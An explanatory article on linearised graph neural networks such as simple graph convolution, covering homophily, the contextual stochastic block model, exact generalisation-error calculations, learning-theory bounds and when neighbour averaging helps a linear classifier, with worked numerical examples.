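# Linearised graph neural networks: what they explain about learning on graphs and where they fail

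## What is left of a graph neural network when its nonlinearities are removed?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers that cite one another or people who know one another. It keeps a list of numbers for every node, and each layer updates that list using the node's own numbers and those of its neighbours. Like other neural networks, it usually applies a simple nonlinear function after each layer. A linearised GNN leaves those functions out. It takes little compute to train and is also the version best understood theoretically. In *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026) surveyed the mathematical work on how well GNNs predict and found precise error rates for trained networks only in the linear case.

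### Predicting labels on a graph

A graph of N nodes has an adjacency matrix A, with a 1 in row i and column j where a link joins nodes i and j, and a 0 elsewhere. Each node also has F numerical features, which form one row of an N × F matrix X. In the citation network Cora, a common test case, the nodes are 2,708 papers, the 1,433 features describe the words in each paper, and every paper belongs to one of seven classes. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained their model on 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all, and measured its accuracy on 1,000 others.

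This kind of task is called transductive learning. The whole graph and the features of every node are available during training, and the model only has to predict the missing labels. On Cora, the fraction of nodes with labels, ρ, is about 0.05. The training error is the average loss over the labelled nodes, where the loss may be the squared difference between prediction and label, or the cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives the true class a lower probability. The test error is the same average over nodes whose labels the model did not have. Training and test data are less separate here than in ordinary supervised learning, because the features of a test node, though not its label, travel along its links and enter the representations of training nodes.

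Links are useful for this task if they carry information about the classes. Linked nodes may tend to share a class, which is called homophily, or to belong to different classes, which is called heterophily. *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* (Shi, Pan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two with friendships and proteins. If Alice and Bob both know Jane, they may well know each other. If protein A interacts with protein B, a slightly mutated copy of A will probably also interact with B, but not with A. Friendships therefore mostly link similar nodes, while protein interactions mostly link dissimilar ones.

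The usual measure is edge homophily, the fraction of links that join two nodes of the same class. Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, warn that a value near zero does not by itself establish strong heterophily, because with ten classes of equal size, random links give about 0.1. Conversely, *Learning the Graph and the Embedding Together* (2026) notes that one dominant class produces high edge homophily even when the links are random. If 90% of nodes belong to one of two classes, chance alone gives 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Adjusted homophily corrects for both effects by subtracting the value expected in a random graph whose nodes have the same numbers of links.

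### One layer of a graph convolutional network

Linearisation usually starts from the graph convolutional network (GCN) that Kipf and Welling proposed. Each layer takes a matrix H, which has one row per node and initially equals X, and performs three operations on it.

It first averages over neighbours. For this the GCN adds a self-loop to every node, a link from the node to itself, so that the node's own numbers count too. It then weights each link by the degrees of its two ends. If d_i is the number of links at node i, not counting the self-loop, the weight between linked nodes i and j is

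S_ij = 1 / √((d_i + 1)(d_j + 1)),

and the weight of a node on itself is 1/(d_i + 1). These weights make up the propagation matrix S, and the averaging step is the product SH. Next comes a multiplication by a matrix W of learned weights, the same for all nodes, which mixes the features of each node with one another. Last, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative number by zero. In one line, the new representation is ReLU(SHW).

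Three nodes in a row, 1–2–3, are enough to follow the averaging by hand. With self-loops the degrees are 2, 3 and 2, so that

S = [0.50, 0.41, 0; 0.41, 0.33, 0.41; 0, 0.41, 0.50],

with semicolons between the rows. Give each node a single feature, equal to 1 at node 1 and 0 at the other two. One round of averaging turns (1, 0, 0) into about (0.50, 0.41, 0). Node 1 keeps half of its value, node 2 picks up some of it, and node 3, which has no link to node 1, still has nothing. "Average" is a slightly loose word here, since the weights in a row of S need not add up to one; in the middle row they come to 1.15. Some GNNs divide by the degree of the receiving node alone, which gives a true mean and would leave node 2 with 0.33.

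The last layer of a GCN has no ReLU. It ends in a softmax, a function that turns the scores of each node into probabilities for the classes. A two-layer GCN therefore computes

softmax(S ReLU(S X W₁) W₂).

The GCN uses the graph only through the two factors S. Without them, it would be an ordinary neural network that takes each node's features as input and ignores the links.

### Taking out the ReLUs

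In *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) asked how much the ReLUs contribute. Their motivation was partly historical, since machine learning has tended to begin with simple models and add complexity where those fell short. The linear perceptron came before multilayer networks, and hand-designed linear image filters came before convolutional networks with learned ones. GCNs came directly from deep learning, without a simpler linear model first, which Wu and colleagues call a "glaring historic omission of a simpler predecessor". They therefore set out to derive the simplest linear model that could have come before the GCN.

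Their argument turns on what depth does in a GCN. In an ordinary multilayer network, more layers allow features to build on earlier features. In a GCN, each layer also extends the reach of every node by one link, so that after K layers a node has information from nodes K links away. Wu and colleagues conjectured that most of the benefit comes from this repeated averaging and little from the nonlinearity. If so, the ReLUs can go. Dropping them from a K-layer GCN, and keeping only the softmax at the end, leaves

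softmax(S ⋯ S S X Θ₁ Θ₂ ⋯ Θ_K),

where Θ₁ to Θ_K are the weight matrices of the layers. All the averaging now stands to the left of X and all the weights to the right, with nothing in between to keep the layers apart. The K copies of S multiply out to S^K. The product of the weight matrices is again just a matrix, and one may as well learn it directly and write it as Θ. The result is the simple graph convolution (SGC):

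softmax(S^K X Θ).

S^K X does not depend on the labels or on any learned weight, so it can be computed once, before training. Training then fits logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, to the averaged features. For Cora, the model has a single weight matrix with 1,433 × 7 = 10,031 entries, whatever the value of K.

On the three-node path, the second round of averaging turns (0.50, 0.41, 0) into about (0.42, 0.34, 0.17). Node 3 now receives part of a feature that started two links away, as it would in a two-layer GCN. The values have also moved closer together. S^K acts as a low-pass filter, which damps differences between neighbouring nodes. Too many rounds cause oversmoothing, which leaves few usable differences.

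The effect of removing the ReLU is visible when the two end nodes in the example start with opposite values, (1, 0, −1). In SGC, the first round gives (0.50, 0, −0.50) and the second gives (0.25, 0, −0.25). The contributions from the two ends cancel at the middle node in every round, so its value is 0, just as it would be if both ends had started at zero. A ReLU between the rounds, with the learned weight set to 1, changes (0.50, 0, −0.50) to (0.50, 0, 0), and the second round then gives (0.25, 0.20, 0). The middle node's value is now positive, which distinguishes this case from the one where both ends start at zero.

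In 2019 benchmarks, SGC came close to the GCN on most node-classification tasks, which supported the conjecture that the GCN's nonlinearities matter little. Later results support it less. In *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026), on every dataset tested, at least one nonlinear function in the propagation step beat the linear version.

### What "linear" means here

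SGC is linear in some respects and not in others, and these are often confused. Whether it is linear in a given respect depends on its scores, S^K X Θ, and not on the final softmax, which is nonlinear. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

For a fixed graph and fixed features, the scores are linear in the weights Θ, which makes training easy. Logistic regression on S^K X is a convex problem, so every local minimum is a global one. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, the problem becomes ordinary least squares.

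For a given graph and given weights, the scores are also linear in the features, so the effects of separate features add up. A value of 1 at node 1 of the path produces (0.42, 0.34, 0.17) after two rounds, a value of 1 at node 3 produces the mirror image, and both together produce the sum, (0.58, 0.68, 0.58). In a GCN, the effects need not add up. In the example with opposite values, the ReLU kept the contribution of one end and deleted that of the other.

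The scores are not linear in the graph and features jointly, or even in the graph alone. Take the feature (1, 0, 0) again and look at node 3 after two rounds. It gets 0 if only link 1–2 or only link 2–3 is present, but 0.17 if both are. If the scores were linear in the graph, the effects of the two links would add up and node 3 would still get 0. They are not linear because S^K multiplies entries of the adjacency matrix with one another, and then with the features. Dividing by degrees adds a further nonlinearity. Shi and colleagues therefore consider the label "linear" misleading, since the graph is as much a part of the input as the features are. They add that in many applications people construct the graph from the features, for instance by linking similar nodes. In that case a change in X also changes S, and the scores are no longer linear in the features.

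Unlike a linear model of tabular data, which cannot respond to combinations of columns, a linear GNN can respond to combinations of links. This is one reason its behaviour is richer than the name suggests. Its weaknesses arise because, once the graph is given, it cannot treat a feature differently depending on the values of other features.

### Models that share the name

Papers use "linear GNN" for at least two further models, and results about them do not automatically hold for SGC.

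One of them, the linear GNN defined in *How Powerful are Spectral Graph Neural Networks* (Wang and Zhang, 2022), learns how to average. It computes g(L)XW, where L = I − P is the normalised Laplacian, P is the degree-normalised adjacency matrix without self-loops, and g is a polynomial whose coefficients are learned along with the weights W. The degree of the polynomial still limits the number of rounds, but the model can add and subtract the results of different rounds. On the path, P sends (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0.71, 0) after one round and to (0.5, 0, 0.5) after two. Twice the second result minus the original feature is (0, 0, 1), so a learned filter can move the feature from one end of the path to the other. A two-round SGC with this one feature can only multiply (0.42, 0.34, 0.17) by a number, so whatever it learns, node 1 has the score furthest from zero.

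Wang and Zhang proved that their model can produce any single column of predictions if the polynomial's degree is high enough, L has no repeated eigenvalues, and the features have some component along each eigenvector of L. On the path, the feature (1, 0, 0) meets the last condition, but (0, 1, 0) does not. With (0, 1, 0), no polynomial can give the two end nodes different scores, because nothing in the input distinguishes them. The theorem covers only what the model can express, so a filter fitted to a few labels may still be wrong about the others. It does not apply to SGC, whose filter is fixed in advance.

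Pasa, Navarin and colleagues (2021) show in *Simple Graph Convolutional Networks* that SGC is a special case of their Linear Graph Convolution, which learns one coefficient for each power of the matrix. Apart from a slightly different normalisation, SGC sets the last power's coefficient to 1 and all the others to 0. Because the Linear Graph Convolution multiplies learned coefficients by learned weights, its scores are no longer linear in all the parameters together. Shi and colleagues avoid this by choosing the coefficients beforehand and training only the weights.

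The other model with this name can compute only what SGC can, but it trains differently. In *Optimization of Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) remove the nonlinearities but keep each layer's weight matrix separate instead of merging them all into one Θ. Suppose two layers have a single weight each, a and b, and the loss is (ab − 1)², which is smallest when ab = 1. The loss is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but it is 1 halfway between them, at a = b = 0, so it is not convex. The gradient also vanishes at a = b = 0, so training that starts there never moves. With the merged weight θ = ab, the loss is the parabola (θ − 1)², and training can reach the minimum from any starting point. Xu and colleagues chose the separate form because it keeps these complications of training real networks.

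Some hybrid models are linear only in their propagation step. *Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs using Graph Neural Networks* (2026) analyses one that spreads the features over the graph without any activation function and then passes them to a deep ReLU network, so its predictions are not linear in the weights or the features.

### A random graph with known answers

Theorists need a model of how the data arise if they are to calculate the test error of SGC rather than measure it on particular datasets. Most use the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), where "contextual" refers to the features. Deshpande, Montanari and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Contextual Stochastic Block Models* by combining two older models, one for graphs with communities and one for noisy high-dimensional data.

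Each of the N nodes has a hidden class y_i, either +1 or −1, and the two classes are about equally large. Every pair of nodes is linked or not by an independent random draw. The probability of a link is c_in/N within a class and c_out/N between classes, with

c_in = d + λ√d and c_out = d − λ√d.

Here d is the average number of links per node and λ is the graph signal. A positive λ makes the graph homophilic, a negative one makes it heterophilic, and at λ = 0 the links are pure noise. The features of node i are

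x_i = √(μ/N) y_i u + ξ_i,

where u is a hidden direction common to all nodes and ξ_i is noise specific to the node. Both have F independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/F. The class thus shifts a node's features a little way along u or against it, and the feature signal μ sets the size of the shift. The ratio γ = N/F stays constant as the graph grows.

Numbers help to see how faint these signals are. Let d = 30, λ = 0.8, μ = 1 and γ = 2. A typical node then has about 17 neighbours of its own class and 13 of the other, an edge homophily of 0.57. As for the features, someone who knew u exactly and ignored the graph would classify about 76% of nodes correctly, but u is hidden too. Deshpande and colleagues worked out when it is possible to do better than chance without any labels at all. The graph alone suffices if |λ| exceeds 1, the features alone if μ exceeds √γ, and the two together if

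λ² + μ²/γ > 1.

In the example, neither source is enough by itself, since 0.8 is below 1 and 1 is below 1.41. Together they give 0.64 + 0.5 = 1.14, just over the combined threshold of 1. Deshpande and colleagues proved the combined condition for graphs with large average degree and derived it for sparser graphs using non-rigorous methods from statistical physics.

Other papers write the link probabilities as p within a class and q between classes, and measure the graph signal by N(p − q)/√(N(p + q)), which equals λ up to a factor of √2. A more substantial difference is the strength of the signals. Shi and colleagues hold λ and μ constant as N grows, so the problem stays hard on large graphs. Some earlier work let the signals grow with N, in which case the classes can become perfectly separable after a round of averaging, and there is little to learn about test error.

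In the CSBM, the links and the features are both noisy, but both depend on the same two classes. Ayday and colleagues note that in real data the links may form different groups from those the features suggest, so an improvement from averaging in the CSBM need not carry over to such graphs.

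## Why do theorists study the linear model instead of the full network?

The CSBM specifies how the data are generated, but the test error also depends on the weights learned from the data. A formula gives these weights for SGC with squared error, but no such formula exists for a GCN with ReLUs. Theoretical approaches to GNNs differ mainly in how they work without one.

### A formula for the trained weights

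SGC averages the features once, before training, so Z = S^K X is a fixed matrix. Suppose that M = ρN of the nodes have labels, +1 or −1. Let Z_L contain the rows of Z for these nodes and y_L their labels. Ridge regression looks for the weights w that minimise

(1/M) ‖y_L − Z_L w‖² + (r/N) ‖w‖²,

the average squared error on the labelled nodes plus a penalty on large weights. Shi and colleagues train their model with this loss. It is quadratic in w, and setting its gradient to zero gives

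w* = (Z_Lᵀ Z_L + rρI)⁻¹ Z_Lᵀ y_L.

The scores of all nodes are Zw*, and the sign of a score is the predicted class.

Two rounds of averaging on the three-node path with the feature (1, 0, 0) gave Z = (0.42, 0.34, 0.17). Suppose only node 1 has a label, +1. Without a penalty, w* = 1/0.42 = 2.4 and the scores are (1, 0.82, 0.40). With r = 0.3, so that rρ = 0.1, the weight shrinks to 1.5 and the scores to (0.63, 0.52, 0.25). The loss doesn't include nodes 2 and 3, but their scores are nonzero because averaging gave them some of node 1's feature.

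The same solution has a second form, which uses only the inner products between the smoothed features of different nodes. If G = ZZᵀ, the scores of the unlabelled nodes are

G_UL (G_LL + rρI)⁻¹ y_L,

where U stands for the unlabelled nodes and L for the labelled ones. For Cora with 140 labels, this means inverting a 140 × 140 matrix instead of a 1,433 × 1,433 one. It also matters for the theory of very wide networks, discussed below.

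Logistic regression has no closed-form solution, but with a ridge penalty its loss is strictly convex and has exactly one minimum. The trained weights therefore depend only on the data, which is enough for much of the theory. In a network with ReLUs, the trained weights usually also depend on the random starting weights, the step size and when training stops.

### Averaging over random data

When the weights are a known function of the data, theorists can calculate their average error. In *Exact Generalisation Error Exposes Benchmarks Skew Graph Neural Networks Success (or Failure)*, Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026) do this for a fixed graph, assuming that each node's label is a linear function of hidden features plus random noise of variance σ². They set the ridge penalty to match that variance. They then split every signal on the graph into the eigenvectors of the Laplacian,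 which are patterns that range from smooth to rapidly alternating. Each round of averaging multiplies each pattern by a known factor.

The error is then a sum with one term per pattern. Let b be the strength of a pattern in the hidden features, a its strength in the smoothed features that the model receives, and ν = σ²/M the noise per label. If the true weights have no preferred direction, the term simplifies to

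(ν²b + νa²) / (a + ν)².

The first part is signal that the penalty suppresses, and the second is label noise that the model fits. With b = 1 and ν = 0.1, the term is 1 if averaging removes the pattern (a = 0), 0.09 if a = 1, and 0.10 if a = 10. It is smallest when a = b. The formula therefore shows which patterns a filter should keep for a given graph, and how strongly. It requires that the hidden and observed features consist of the same patterns, and that the labelled nodes have the same feature covariance as the whole graph.

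In the CSBM the graph is random too, which makes the average harder to calculate. Shi and colleagues let N, F and M grow in fixed proportion, so that the test error approaches a single value that depends only on λ, μ, γ, ρ and r. They derive this value using the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and a conjecture that replacing the zeros and ones of the adjacency matrix with Gaussian numbers leaves the error unchanged. Simulations with 5,000 nodes agree closely with the results.

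Duranthon and Zdeborová (2024), in *Asymptotic generalization error of a single-layer graph convolutional network*, extended the calculation to any convex loss. They reduced a model with thousands of weights to twelve numbers that solve a system of twelve equations. Because this gives the exact error rather than an upper bound, they could compare it with the Bayes-optimal accuracy and work out how much of the shortfall comes from the model and how much from noise that no method could overcome.

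So far, the technique has been limited to one layer of trained weights. Duranthon and Zdeborová (2025), in *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks*, allow any number of rounds of averaging but train only one layer, because several layers of trained weights remain "a major issue".

### Bounds that avoid the trained weights

The older approach does not need to know which weights training finds. A uniform bound holds for every network in a class at once and has the form

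test error ≤ training error + complexity of the class.

In *Learning Theory Can (Sometimes) Explain Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, Esser, Vankadara and Ghoshdastidar (2021) tried two measures of complexity on GNNs. One is the VC dimension, the largest number of nodes to which the class can assign every possible combination of two labels. For a linear GNN it equals the smallest of F, the rank of S and the widths of the hidden layers. For a GNN with ReLUs, they proved that it is at most D, the smaller of the rank of S and the width of the last hidden layer. With probability 1 − δ, the error over all nodes then exceeds the training error by at most

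√( (8/M) (D ln(eM) + ln(4/δ)) ).

For a two-class task with 140 labels, as many as on Cora, a hidden layer of 16 units and 95% confidence, the limit is 2.4, which excludes nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. About 1,050 labels would lower the limit to 1, and about 170,000 would lower it to 0.1, but Cora has only 2,708 nodes. The graph does not appear in the formula in this example, because the width of 16 is smaller than the rank of S. In a very wide network the rank appears, but on typical connected graphs it is of order N, so the limit exceeds 1 for any number of labels.

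The other measure, transductive Rademacher complexity, is more informative. It measures how closely the class can match random labels on the given graph. Apart from constants and a simpler term, the bound of Esser and colleagues is proportional to

‖S‖^K · ‖SX‖ · √(ln N),

where ‖S‖ is the largest row sum of S, and ‖SX‖ is the length of the longest column of SX. The factor ‖S‖ shows why normalisation helps. On the path, the largest row sum is 1.15 with degree normalisation and 3 without it, so over two layers the factor is 1.3 in one case and 9 in the other. On a graph with a node of degree 100, the unnormalised factor would be 101 per layer.

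The factor ‖SX‖ accounts for the interaction between the graph and the features, which earlier bounds left out. If both reflect the same classes, neighbours reinforce one another's features, so ‖SX‖ is large and the bound rises. Esser and colleagues also saw the generalisation error rise in their simulations. They found this counterintuitive and suggested that poor alignment between graph and features may prevent overfitting. Ayday and colleagues' exact formula leads to a different view, in which only information shared by the graph and the features contributes to the prediction.

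Esser and colleagues could compare only the trend of their bound with experiments, because the bound exceeds 1. Part of the excess comes from general terms that do not involve the network. For 140 labels among 2,708 nodes, at 95% confidence, these terms alone can reach 0.57. The predicted trend with depth was only partly right, because the bound grows exponentially while the measured error rose clearly over the first three layers and then more slowly. Duranthon and Zdeborová add that the bound increases with N, so it guarantees nothing on very large graphs.

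### True but uninformative

These bounds are all correct but loose, because they must hold for the worst network in the class, even if training would never reach it, and because almost every inequality in a proof loosens them further. A bound of 2.4, for example, does not constrain the shape of a learning curve that always stays between 0 and 1.

A bound can also move in the opposite direction to the error. The VC bound falls steadily as the number of labels grows, whereas in the exact calculations more labels can raise the test error. *Generalization Error of Graph Neural Networks in the Mean-field Regime* (Aminian, He and colleagues, 2024) compares earlier bounds for networks that classify whole graphs. Several of these bounds grow with the width h of the hidden layer, at rates between √h and h⁴, but the measured generalisation error fell when Aminian and colleagues increased h from 4 to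 256.

### What linearity changes in a proof

In *Generalization Bounds for Spectral GNNs via Fourier Domain Analysis*, Martirosyan, Malitesta and colleagues (2026) obtained much tighter bounds by changing coordinates. They study GNNs whose layers apply polynomial filters with learned coefficients. They represent a signal by its component along each eigenvector of the normalised adjacency matrix instead of its value at each node, so a filter just multiplies each component by a number. For a seven-layer GCN, their bound is around 10⁵, compared with around 10¹⁴ for the bound of Esser and colleagues.

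Neither figure is useful for predicting an error rate, but the proofs show the benefit of removing the nonlinearity. Martirosyan and colleagues prove one theorem for networks with activation functions and another for linear networks with a single output. The linear bound is tighter by a factor of √N, which is about 52 for a graph the size of Cora.

To measure the complexity of a class of networks, theorists draw a Gaussian random number for every node, which gives a noise vector g. They then find the network in the class whose outputs f best match the noise, meaning that g·f is largest, and average this largest value over many draws of g.

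For the nonlinear network, the proof first bounds g·f, where g is the noise vector, by the product of the two lengths, ‖g‖‖f‖, and then bounds ‖f‖ layer by layer. The length of g is about √N. The first bound allows for outputs that point exactly along g, whatever g is. For the linear network, the layers multiply out, so the weights can be separated from the features and from g. The proof takes the worst case over the weights first and averages over g last. Because the entries of g are independent, the products of different entries average to zero, and the extra √N does not appear.

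A model with one weight shows how much this matters. Each of 2,708 nodes has the same feature, 1, and the weight lies between −1 and 1. The best match to the noise g is then the absolute value of the sum of g's entries. This averages about 42 because positive and negative entries mostly cancel, while the product of the lengths of g and the feature vector is about 2,700.

The linear proof also treats each frequency separately through all layers, while the nonlinear proof uses the largest amplification at any frequency for every layer after the first. The factor of 52 reflects these proof techniques and doesn't show that nonlinear networks generalise 52 times worse. Martirosyan and colleagues note that other techniques could tighten the nonlinear result.

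Martirosyan and colleagues' bounds have some practical use for ranking models. Across different types and orders of polynomial, the bound for a two-layer nonlinear network had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured gap between test and training loss on Cora, but only 0.36 on Chameleon, a heterophilic network of Wikipedia pages. They write that the bounds are "not direct predictors of test accuracy".

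### Infinite networks and infinite graphs

Other theorists keep the nonlinearity and let the network or the graph grow without limit. Ayday and colleagues survey the case where the hidden layers of a GNN become infinitely wide. With suitable random starting weights, the trained network approaches its first-order Taylor expansion around those weights. This expansion also linearises the GNN, but only in its weights. It keeps the ReLUs, so it is still nonlinear in the features. With squared error, the network's predictions follow the second form of the ridge solution above, with a matrix called the neural tangent kernel in place of ZZᵀ. In a simpler version, the Gaussian process limit, only the last layer is trained.

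The kernel still contains S, so theorists can use it to study how normalisation or depth affects a wide GCN on a particular graph. An exact average over random graphs is harder to compute because existing convergence proofs hold either N or the width fixed while the other grows, and a learning curve for the CSBM would need both to grow together.

Mean-field theory describes an infinitely wide hidden layer by a probability distribution over the weights of a single neuron. Aminian and colleagues add a penalty that keeps this distribution close to a chosen starting one. Under a convexity assumption, the training problem then has a unique solution, much as ridge regression does. They prove an upper bound on the expected generalisation error that does not depend on width and shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training graphs. Earlier bounds shrank only as one over the square root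 of that number. The result requires bounded features and neuron outputs, and it covers only networks with one hidden layer that classify independent graphs. It does not carry over to the task on Cora, where the nodes belong to a single graph and are not independent.

Graphon theory describes how a GNN behaves as its graph grows. A graphon is a function that gives the density of links between any two positions on a line from 0 to 1, and a sequence of ever larger dense graphs can converge to one. Along such a sequence, a GNN with fixed weights converges to a limiting operator, and on a graph with N nodes the discrepancy is of order 1/√N. This helps to explain why weights learned on one graph can work on a larger graph of the same kind, but the theory does not give the test error of the trained weights.

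### The gap that remains

In May 2026, Ayday and colleagues concluded in their survey that, on random graphs, theorists can give statistical guarantees for a trained GNN only if it is linear. The restriction to random graphs matters because uniform bounds do cover trained nonlinear networks, though they don't give a precise error rate. The survey lists three papers that study learned weights, including one by Shi and colleagues, and all three use linear models. The two papers by Duranthon and Zdeborová also belong on this list and are consistent with the survey's conclusion.

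For nonlinear GNNs on the CSBM, the survey reports existence results. If the graph has enough links and the feature signal is not too weak, there are weights with which a one-layer GCN with a sigmoid activation classifies every node correctly, even when no linear classifier could do so from the features alone. The theorem does not establish whether training finds these weights from a few labels, and Ayday and colleagues call this the central open problem.

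Two papers from February 2026 study nonlinear networks. *Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs using Graph Neural Networks* gives upper and lower bounds on the error of a model with a deep ReLU network. The bounds depend on how far training ends from the best possible fit, and they show that poor optimisation keeps the error above a certain level. They are rates with unspecified constants, so they do not give a learning curve. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* tracks gradient descent on a two-layer nonlinear network as the number of samples and the input dimension grow in proportion. It identifies a threshold for feature learning, measured in samples per dimension, that depends on the activation function, the width and the starting weights. Analysing a nonlinear GNN would need a similar calculation, but the networks in that paper have no graph.

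### Is a solvable model a faithful one?

Theorists have a good reason to start with the linear model, because they can solve it, but this is not evidence that a GCN behaves the same way. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the calculations are possible thanks to the linear model's single minimum, which most nonlinear networks lack.

Duranthon and Zdeborová concede much of this and call the single layer "a clear limitation". They reply that even for ordinary networks without a graph, the theory of learning from limited data is well developed only for one layer and partly developed for two. Current methods cannot analyse richer GNNs directly, and Duranthon and Zdeborová hope to develop better methods by solving the simple case. This is a sensible reason to study the simple case first, but it does not justify applying the results to a GCN in the meantime.

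They also point out, as do Ayday and colleagues, that linear GNNs can be about as accurate as nonlinear ones. This is weaker support for studying the linear model than it may seem, because two models can have the same accuracy on a benchmark and still respond differently to more labels, more noise or more layers, and the theory is about those responses.

More relevant evidence comes from comparing how the linear and nonlinear networks behave. Ayday and colleagues report that trends in their experiments with nonlinear GNNs match their formula. Shi and colleagues found several of their predicted effects in nonlinear networks on real data, including the benefit of a negative self-loop weight on heterophilic graphs. However, the agreement is qualitative and incomplete. On Cora, a one-layer linear network showed double descent in both test error and accuracy as the number of labels grew. With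 two layers and ReLUs, test error still peaked, but accuracy rose almost steadily, with little of the drop that the linear model would have led one to expect over part of the range.

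## When does averaging over neighbours help a linear classifier, and when does it hurt?

SGC is an ordinary linear classifier applied to averaged features, so any advantage it has over a classifier that ignores the links must come from the averaging. One round of averaging partly cancels the noise of several neighbours, which makes a node's class easier to recognise. But neighbours from the other class dilute the class signal, which makes it harder. Averaging helps when the noise reduction outweighs the dilution.

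### Signal and noise with d neighbours

Suppose a single feature equals +m for nodes of one class and −m for nodes of the other, plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. A classifier that predicts the class from the sign of this feature is right with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a signal-to-noise ratio m/s of 0.5, it is right 69% of the time.

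Now replace the feature of each node by the mean over its d neighbours, a fraction h of which belong to the node's own class. For a node whose own signal is +m, the neighbours' signals average to

hm − (1 − h)m = (2h − 1)m.

The mean of d independent noise terms has standard deviation s/√d. Averaging therefore multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by

|2h − 1| √d.

With d = 10 and h = 0.8, the factor is 0.6 × 3.16 = 1.9, so averaging raises the ratio from 0.5 to 0.95 and accuracy from 69% to 83%. At h = 0.5, the contributions of the two classes cancel, and the averaged feature carries no information about the node's class, however many neighbours it has. At h = 0.2, the signal is as strong as at h = 0.8 but has the opposite sign. A classifier trained on the averaged feature learns a negative weight and again reaches 83%. One trained on the raw feature and applied to the averaged one would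 be right only 17% of the time.

Averaging helps if the factor exceeds 1, so with 10 neighbours h must be above 0.66 or below 0.34. With 4 neighbours the limits are 0.75 and 0.25, and with 100 they are 0.55 and 0.45. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (Ma, Shah and colleagues, 2021) derives the same condition for the CSBM. If nodes link with probability p within a class and q between classes, a node benefits when it has more than (p + q)²/(p − q)² neighbours.

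For a node of average degree in the CSBM, (2h − 1)√d equals the graph signal λ. In the earlier example with λ = 0.8, replacing a node's features with its neighbours' average would therefore weaken the class signal, even though the links carry information about the classes. Self-loops reduce this loss because they keep the node's own features in the average.

### What the calculation leaves out

In the calculation, exactly a fraction h of each node's neighbours belong to its own class. In a random graph, this fraction varies from node to node. If each of 10 neighbours belongs to the node's class with probability 0.8, about 3% of nodes have at least as many neighbours from the other class as from their own. When the features are weak, this variation makes little difference, lowering accuracy in the example from 83% to 81%.

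Variation in the mix of neighbours' classes can reverse the result when the features are strong. If m/s = 3, the raw feature classifies 99.9% of nodes correctly. The factor is still 1.9, which suggests that averaging should help, but accuracy falls to 97.8%. Almost all nodes were already classified correctly, and those with an unlucky mix of neighbours are now misclassified. Ma and colleagues also leave this variation out of their noise term, so their condition is reliable only when the features are weak.

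The noise may not be independent either. Papers that cite one another may use similar vocabulary for reasons unrelated to their class, and averaging does not cancel noise that neighbours share. If the noise in every pair of neighbours has a correlation of 0.2, the factor for 10 neighbours at h = 0.8 drops from 1.9 to 1.1. The calculation also takes the direction in which the classes differ as given, whereas a real classifier has to learn it from a limited number of labels.

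With more than two classes, a single number h no longer describes the neighbourhoods. Ma and colleagues show that, before any nonlinearity, the expected average for a node depends only on the mix of classes among its neighbours. Nodes of one class therefore cluster around one point, more tightly the more neighbours they have. Averaging makes two classes indistinguishable if their neighbours have the same mix of classes, but it can separate them even when most neighbours belong to other classes.

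They tested this on Cora by adding links between classes according to a fixed pattern. For example, half of the new neighbours for papers in one class came from a second class and half from a third. As edge homophily fell from 0.81 to 0.25, the accuracy of a GCN first dropped and then rose to 86%, higher than on the original graph. When they instead chose the classes of the new neighbours at random, accuracy kept falling. A GCN can therefore do very well or very badly on graphs with low edge homophily.

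Results on real heterophilic graphs are similarly mixed. On Chameleon and Squirrel, two graphs of Wikipedia pages with edge homophily just above 0.2, Ma and colleagues measured accuracies of 68% and 54% for a GCN, against 48% and 32% for a neural network that ignored the links. On four other heterophilic datasets, the GCN did worse than the network that ignored the links. In one of these, Actor, nodes of every class had almost the same mix of classes among their neighbours.

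### How far apart the classes must be

Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021), in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, asked a stricter question about the CSBM: when can a linear classifier get every labelled node right, with and without one round of averaging? This requires a hyperplane that separates the labelled nodes of the two classes.

In their version of the model, the average features of the two classes are a distance Δ apart, and the noise has standard deviation 1/√F in every direction. A node has about D = N(p + q)/2 links. Averaging takes the plain mean over a node and its neighbours. Their theorem has three parts, all for large graphs:

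- Without the graph, no hyperplane separates the classes if Δ is at most a constant times 1/√F, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in F.
- After one round of averaging, a separating hyperplane exists with probability approaching 1 if Δ is much larger than log N/√(FD).
- If Δ is at most a constant times 1/√(FD), averaging is not enough either. They prove this part for a collection of many graphs from the same model.

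Averaging therefore reduces the distance needed between the classes by a factor of about √D, ignoring logarithms. With 100 links per node, the classes can be about ten times closer together. The proof uses the same reasoning as the calculation above. Averaging multiplies the distance between the class means by (p − q)/(p + q) = 2h − 1 and divides the noise by √D.

Baranwal (2024), in *Statistical Foundations for Learning on Graphs*, later restated the result in a form that makes this connection explicit. Separation after averaging requires that

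(|p − q|/(p + q)) · √D · (signal-to-noise ratio of the raw features)

be much larger than √(log N). The left side is the improved signal-to-noise ratio from the calculation. The right side appears because every node must be right, including the one with the worst noise. Among N Gaussian values, the largest is about √(2 ln N), which is 3.5 for 400 nodes.

The original theorem requires p and q to be much larger than (log N)²/N, so the average degree must grow faster than (log N)². With that many links, every node has close to the expected mix of neighbours. The difference between p and q must also remain a fixed share of their sum, and N must grow faster than F log F but no faster than some power of F.

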